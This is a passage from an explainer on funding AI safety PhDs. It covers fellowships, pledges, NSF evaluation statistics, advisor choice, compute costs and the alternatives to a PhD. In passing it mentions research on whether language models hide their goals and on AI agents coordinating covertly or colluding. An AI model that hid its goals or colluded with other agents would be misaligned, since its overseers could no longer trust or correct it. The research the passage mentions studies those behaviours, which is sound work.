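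Published criticism of the pledge is hard to find. An obvious objection is that these companies have the strongest models and do much of the research on making them safe, so the pledge discourages some trained safety researchers from taking jobs where they might do the most good. FLI could answer that researchers with large shareholdings in a company are less likely to criticize it, and that their work may help the company move faster. The pledge makes sense if FLI is right about the effect of joining these companies, but safety researchers disagree about that. Unlike a research assistantship, the pledge restricts a student after the payments stop, because it affects where she can afford to work.

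The Future of Life Institute accepted no fellowship applications in autumn 2026, so nobody can take on the pledge for now. The institute says it is pausing to reassess the programme's direction, and it has no timeline for reopening. Its notice was still up on 25 November 2026. If the fellowship returns, its conditions may be different.

The pause also covers the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships*, which offered the same money for research on reducing risks from AI competition between the two countries. One possible topic was which political conditions would make cooperation work. FLI lists five fellows, at universities in Britain, Denmark and the US, and doesn't mention the pledge when describing this fellowship.

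### What students can still apply for

The Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship is open until 20 December 2026, but it no longer pays fellows a stipend. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity, funds research on how AI agents with different objectives cooperate or come into conflict. In the fellowship's first round, which closed in October 2024, the foundation offered up to $40,000 a year for living expenses, plus tuition where needed. A student with a $25,000 stipend from elsewhere could get another $15,000.

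The second round was less generous. The Cooperative AI Foundation chose 14 fellows from 240 applications, or about 6%, according to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. Only those ranked in the top 1% of applicants, presumably two or three people, got up to $40,000 a year in living expenses for up to three years.

In the current round, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers fellows $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 a year for wellbeing and productivity, small equipment grants, and travel to the foundation's events. It doesn't cover tuition or living stipends. The fellowship lasts one year, and fellows can apply to extend it if they stay focused on cooperative AI. A student could use the money for experiments that her advisor's grant doesn't cover, but she would still need a stipend from another source.

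Students anywhere in the world can apply, whether they have already started a PhD or plan to start in 2027. They can hold other funding at the same time. Annie Ulichney, a statistics student at Berkeley, became a Cooperative AI fellow in 2026 while NSF was supporting her PhD.

The topic has to involve several agents, and the foundation generally won't fund work on aligning one AI system with one person. The robotics student's plan to test whether a language model hides its goals would probably fall outside the scope, but she might qualify if she studied whether several models help each other hide something. One of the 2026 fellows is studying the internal mechanisms that let AI agents coordinate covertly, and another is building a test environment with decoy agents that try to detect collusion.

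Companies fund some safety PhDs too. In October 2026, Mace AI (2026) announced a fellowship for one doctoral student in Chirag Agarwal's University of Virginia laboratory, which studies the interpretability and safety of AI systems. The fellowship covers the 2026–27 academic year and can be renewed. Because the money is for a student in that laboratory, it is more like an advisor's grant for safety research than a fellowship a student could take to another university.

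Of these programmes, only Coefficient Giving's could pay a new applicant's living costs in December 2026 without tying her to one laboratory, whether she was American or foreign.

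## What changes when a student brings their own money

Winning a fellowship could help a student get into a lab, choose an advisor, choose a topic or do better research. Professors and students describe the first two effects fairly clearly. The effect on topic choice looks smaller, though it is the main reason safety students want the money.

### Getting into a lab

In *Funding is All You Need*, a LessWrong forum post, a former startup founder describes applying to seven PhD programmes in 2021 to study how computers process language. The founder had a 3.3 grade average in materials engineering and no computer science publications, and all seven rejected the founder. The following April, NSF awarded the founder a fellowship and allowed about three weeks to name a university. The founder emailed 45 professors, arranged nine interviews within 48 hours, and accepted an offer from Columbia two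 weeks later. A few professors replied to complain about the attempt to get around the admissions process.

The founder concludes that unusual candidates should put the NSF application first. Professors want students who will reliably publish, whereas NSF picks so many people that it can take some risks. NSF also accepted about 16% of its applicants at the time, while top computing departments accepted under 2%. But different people apply to each, so applicants can't judge their own chances from these rates. People who won the award and still found no place also have less reason to write a guide. One former NSF fellow warned in reply that, to avoid losing the award during a master's year in England, they had to enrol formally at their old undergraduate university, with about three days to spare, and transfer later.

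The story also doesn't show how much the money mattered apart from the prestige, since professors could see from the award that NSF's reviewers thought well of the founder. Sylvia Herbert, who runs the Safe Autonomous Systems Lab at UC San Diego, tells applicants that an outside fellowship makes it easier to find a spot in any lab, because they fund themselves, and that it will also stand out on a CV.

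### Choosing an advisor and changing one

A student can choose among professors if several are interested. The founder got positive replies from eight. But the founder's account and the MIT computational biology student's both cover only the time before joining a group.

In principle the money should also make it easier to leave, because it moves with the student. The best test of this is *Evaluation of the National Science Foundation’s Graduate Research Fellowship Program* (Bartolone, Halverson and colleagues, 2014), which NSF commissioned from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. It surveyed 7,014 current and former fellows and 3,199 people who had received an honorable mention instead of a fellowship between 1994 and 2011. About 78% of those contacted responded.

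NSF's reviewers sort the best applicants into two groups. Nearly everyone in the top group gets a fellowship, while the second group contains both fellows and honorable mentions. To estimate the fellowship's effect, Bartolone and colleagues compared fellows with honorable mentions within the second group only. They also weighted the answers so that the fellows and honorable mentions had similar backgrounds.

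The table gives some of their estimates in standard deviations. A difference of 0.10 means the average fellow scored higher than 54% of the people with honorable mentions.

| Outcome | Fellows compared with honorable mentions | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities to choose research projects | +0.10 | Yes |
| Ease of changing advisors | +0.02 | No |
| Ease of changing departments | −0.05 | No |
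| Guidance, support and professional development | +0.03 | No |
| Collaboration | 0.00 | No |
| Training or instruction received | −0.10 | Yes |
| Journal articles during graduate school | +0.06 | No |
| Papers presented at international meetings | +0.13 | Yes |
| PhD within ten years | +0.44 | Yes |

In the main analysis, fellows found it no easier to change advisors. They found it slightly easier (0.13) in one alternative model, which adjusted for differences between universities and students. Either way, a fellowship seems to help more with choosing a first advisor than with leaving an advisor. This makes sense, because a student who leaves in the third year still has to find someone else who knows the subject, and may have to abandon half-finished work.

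### Choosing a topic

In the NSF evaluation, fellows reported more opportunity to choose their own projects, but the gain was only a tenth of a standard deviation.

The true benefit for a safety student might be larger, for several reasons. Some of the people with honorable mentions presumably won other fellowships, which would narrow the gap between them and the fellows. NSF pays for only three years, so many fellows also spent time on a grant. And if most students already like their advisor's projects, the average effect could be small even if the money matters a great deal to the few who don't, such as the robotics student who wants to study deception in language models. The survey doesn't measure how much she would gain, and it covers all of NSF's sciences at a time when hardly anyone did a PhD on AI safety.

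Safety researchers who held outside fellowships also offer little support for the stronger claim. In the comments on the post by Gleave and colleagues, Adam Gleave says he had "almost-complete control over how I spent my time" during his PhD. He credits his advisor with wanting high-quality research and not just publications, and doesn't mention his fellowship, which came only in his fifth year.

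Stephen Casper held a Future of Life Institute fellowship during his PhD at MIT, where Dylan Hadfield-Menell advised him in the Algorithmic Alignment Group, according to the institute's *Stephen Casper*. In an interview with Effective Thesis, a service that helps students choose research topics, he says applicants should care most about their fit with a particular professor and with the other students in the lab. He doesn't mention the fellowship there. He had already worked on adversarial attacks for his undergraduate thesis, and his advisor's group works on safety, so he might well have written much the same thesis if a grant had funded him instead.

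Jacob Steinhardt might be the best test of the three, because he had a Hertz fellowship, which can last a whole PhD. He became a fellow in 2012, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt*. He did his PhD at Stanford under Percy Liang, according to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025), a speaker profile from a Singapore AI conference, and he now works on making machine learning reliable and aligned with human values. But it is hard to find anything he has written about what the money changed.

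Rachel Freedman, then a PhD student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, spoke on AI Safety Support's 2021 panel of four PhD students, *AI Safety Applying to Graduate Studies*. She said students at the centre also had a lot of freedom to set their own agendas, and called its research programme "a collection of half-formed PhD student research agendas". She presented this as how the group worked rather than as a privilege of students with fellowships.

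People who do credit the money with giving students more freedom tend to speak in general terms. In the Kiang Lab's *Funding and Fellowships*, the head of a Stanford health research lab tells students that having their own funding gives them more autonomy in choosing a research direction. This is some evidence, since professors might be expected to play down how much their grants constrain students. The startup founder also lists freedom from an advisor's projects as a benefit, but wrote that a month before starting the PhD.

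A funder can narrow a topic too. *Projectification of Doctoral Training*, an article in the journal *Minerva*, argues that public funding of doctoral programmes pushes students to define their research in advance as a project with limits on time, scope and content. Fellowship applications that ask for a research plan could have a similar effect. This didn't happen to the MIT student, who writes in *Fellowship Applications* that they went in a different direction from the one in their application essays.

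### Doing better research

When Bartolone and colleagues compared NSF fellows across all fields with similar people who had just missed out on the fellowship, they found essentially no difference in time to finish the PhD. In computing, fellows who finished took 6.1 years on average, compared with 7.2 years for US citizens and permanent residents in general, but NSF chooses strong students, who probably would have finished sooner anyway.

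Even in that comparison, NSF chose which people in the second group got fellowships rather than picking them at random, and it may have noticed strengths that the weighting missed. The comparison's clearest result is that fellows were more likely to complete a PhD within ten years, which suggests that the money keeps some people from dropping out. Fellows also published more papers and won more grants after graduate school, but they didn't publish significantly more journal articles during it.

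A study of biomedical students is less favourable to fellowships. *Training the scientific workforce* (Blume-Kohout and Adhikari, 2016) combined survey data on US biomedical departments with data on their new PhDs. It used instrumental variables, a method meant to separate the effect of funding from the qualities that help people and departments attract it. More fellowships and traineeships from the National Institutes of Health led departments to enrol more students, especially women. But according to *Illuminating systematic differences in no job offers for STEM doctoral recipients*, students funded mainly by research assistantships were 4.6 to 11 percentage points more likely than those on fellowships to take a research and development job.

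That later article suggests this is because a research assistant's work adds directly to the professor's own output, so the professor gains more from training and managing the assistant than from doing the same for a student with outside money. If fellows are stronger students to begin with, selection should have favoured them, so it can't easily explain why they did worse here. They might have wanted different careers, though. In the NSF evaluation, fellows were about as likely as the comparison group to have research and development as a main part of their job, and the estimate was slightly higher for fellows.

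Neither the biomedical study nor the article that cites it measures how freely students chose their topics. A student could also accept slightly worse training to work on a more important problem, and counts of papers and jobs would miss that benefit.

### What the student still needs from the lab

A robotics professor may be happy to take a student who brings her own funding, but can't tell her whether her test for deception in language models is any good. Gleave and colleagues think this sort of judgement is a large part of what a PhD is for. Testing an idea can take six months, while an experienced mentor can often see at once whether it is promising. A student with a good mentor therefore gets weekly feedback on her ideas instead of spending months testing each one.

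A supervisor's opinion still matters when the supervisor isn't paying. In *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, a safety researcher who quit a PhD in Germany writes that students probably won't pursue a project their supervisor hates, even if it is a good one. The supervisor decides how much time to give the project and whether the thesis is ready. The supervisor also writes a reference letter that the student will need for most academic jobs, so a fellow takes a much bigger risk by ignoring the supervisor than by ignoring the grant's milestones.

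A funded project usually also comes with colleagues. Other students and postdocs on the grasping grant share code, read each other's drafts and become co-authors. Casper told Effective Thesis that because advisors are busy, students in a lab interact mostly with the people at neighbouring desks. If those people all work on robot hands, a student researching deception has nobody nearby to ask about it.

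The NSF evaluation gives some evidence that fellows don't lose much help by bringing their own money. They reported as much guidance and collaboration as the comparison group, and only slightly less training. Professors and administrators said fellows could miss out on the larger projects that research assistants work on, but not in departments where every student joins a lab, as is common in computing. However, the average fellow probably works on something close to the rest of the lab, and students who use their freedom to go furthest from the advisor's subject are likely to lose the most help.

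Students can find some collaborators outside their own university. Casper told the AI Safety Support panel that he had written two papers with someone he had never met. The MIT student has heard from friends that fellowships made it easier to collaborate with people at other universities. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* suggests that students whose own institution turns out badly visit other academic labs or work from a safety hub, such as those in Berkeley, Boston and London. For long visits, a student needs the advisor's goodwill and someone to pay for the travel.

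Computing power is another expense that a stipend doesn't cover. The researcher who quit the German PhD regularly thought of experiments and dropped them because they needed more computing power than was available. Academics can often test an idea on a model with about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but someone with a bigger budget then has to like the result enough to try it at scale. A lack of computing power is less of a constraint in interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), benchmark building and theory.

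FLI's fellowship came with $10,000 for research costs. If a high-end chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent, that buys 4,000 hours, or eight chips for about three weeks. It would pay for many small experiments on existing models, but not for training a large one. NSF gives fellows no research budget, so the robotics student would depend on the professor's machines. If a grant bought time on them for grasping research, she might not be able to use that time for other work.

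Some problems are more basic. Freedman said her Berkeley department at one point didn't have enough desks for everyone, and had no usable Wi-Fi for most of one semester.

### The cost of applying and of waiting a year

The Kiang Lab tells students to start at least six months before a deadline and have a full draft three months before it. Applying takes considerable effort, though not six months of full-time work, and a student who applies to several fellowships has to rewrite the essays for each. The MIT student applied to nearly every fellowship available but doesn't necessarily recommend doing so.

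Some of this work is useful anyway. The founder cut the NSF application to two pages and sent it to universities as a statement of purpose. The MIT student found that writing the essays helped them settle on a coherent research question.

Suppose an NSF application takes 100 hours and the applicant has the 1-in-9 chance of winning expected for 2027. If she would otherwise teach for 15 hours a week, 30 weeks a year, winning would save her 1,350 hours over three years. Applying therefore saves an average of 150 hours, 50 more than it takes, before counting any benefit to her choice of topic. A student whose alternative is a research assistantship on a project she likes would gain much less, because the fellowship would free little time that she wants back.

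Delaying a PhD by a year just to apply again is harder to justify. At the same odds, an applicant who waits a year gains an average of a third of a year of NSF funding. She would need about a 1-in-3 chance of winning to gain, on average, as many funded years as she gave up.

A year of research can be worth it for other reasons. Freedman told the panel that people without an offer should wait and reapply if they can spend the year on research, particularly if they have publications on the way, but that a year of something else is unlikely to help. Gleave would spend one or two years gaining research experience if the first round of applications didn't produce an offer from a top group. He would do this to get into a better group, and a fellowship would be a bonus.

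The case for waiting also depends on how soon AI will transform the world. Gleave and colleagues estimate that learning to lead research takes around five years, which they consider unattractive to someone who expects transformative AI within that time. An extra year of applications lengthens the path, making it even less attractive to that person.

### Other ways to get the same freedom

The most complete alternative is an advisor who already works on safety. The student gets the topic, the expertise and the colleagues, and may not need outside money. These positions are hard to get because many people want to work with the same few professors. A fellowship helps most when such a professor cannot fund a student.

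But applicants needn't limit themselves to professors who use the word "safety". Casper told the panel that students can give too much weight to the label compared with finding a good advisor. Pablo Moreno, another panellist, said nobody at his university really knew about AI safety. He recommends a supervisor who is open to new topics and lets students attend safety camps and conferences.

An advisor's safety grant pays the student but gives her less choice. A grant for testing whether language models deceive people would suit the robotics student, but if she later wanted to study how to protect models from theft, she would again lack funding for the work she wanted to do. The researcher who left the German PhD warns that being hired for a specific project takes away the most attractive part of a PhD, and this applies to safety projects too. But a student who doesn't yet have a firm idea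 of her own may do better to start by joining a well-designed project with experienced colleagues.

A student who teaches also doesn't have to be paid from her advisor's grant, but the 450 hours a year in the example above come to about eleven 40-hour weeks. She can limit her teaching to the years when she needs the money, for example after an NSF fellowship runs out. Teaching is also open to many foreign students. But a student who teaches still needs a source of compute and an advisor who will supervise her thesis.

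Students can also postpone the safety research. Lewis Hammond, also on the panel, knew several people strongly interested in safety who were doing ordinary AI PhDs to build their skills first. The robotics student could learn a lot about running experiments from her work on grasping, and move to safety after she graduates. She would give up several years of direct safety work, which is a serious loss if those years matter most.

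Taking a research job instead of doing a PhD pays better and can come with much more computing power. *AI safety technical research career review* says strong software engineers could apply right now for jobs running experiments, even without a background in machine learning. The former German PhD student adds that the heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. But a job usually offers less freedom to choose a topic. According to Gleave and colleagues, company managers often set the research agenda, and safety nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR often have one already. An employee who agrees with the agenda may not mind. Someone who wants to pursue her own idea would have to persuade a manager instead of a professor, or work independently, with complete freedom but usually no mentor or steady pay.
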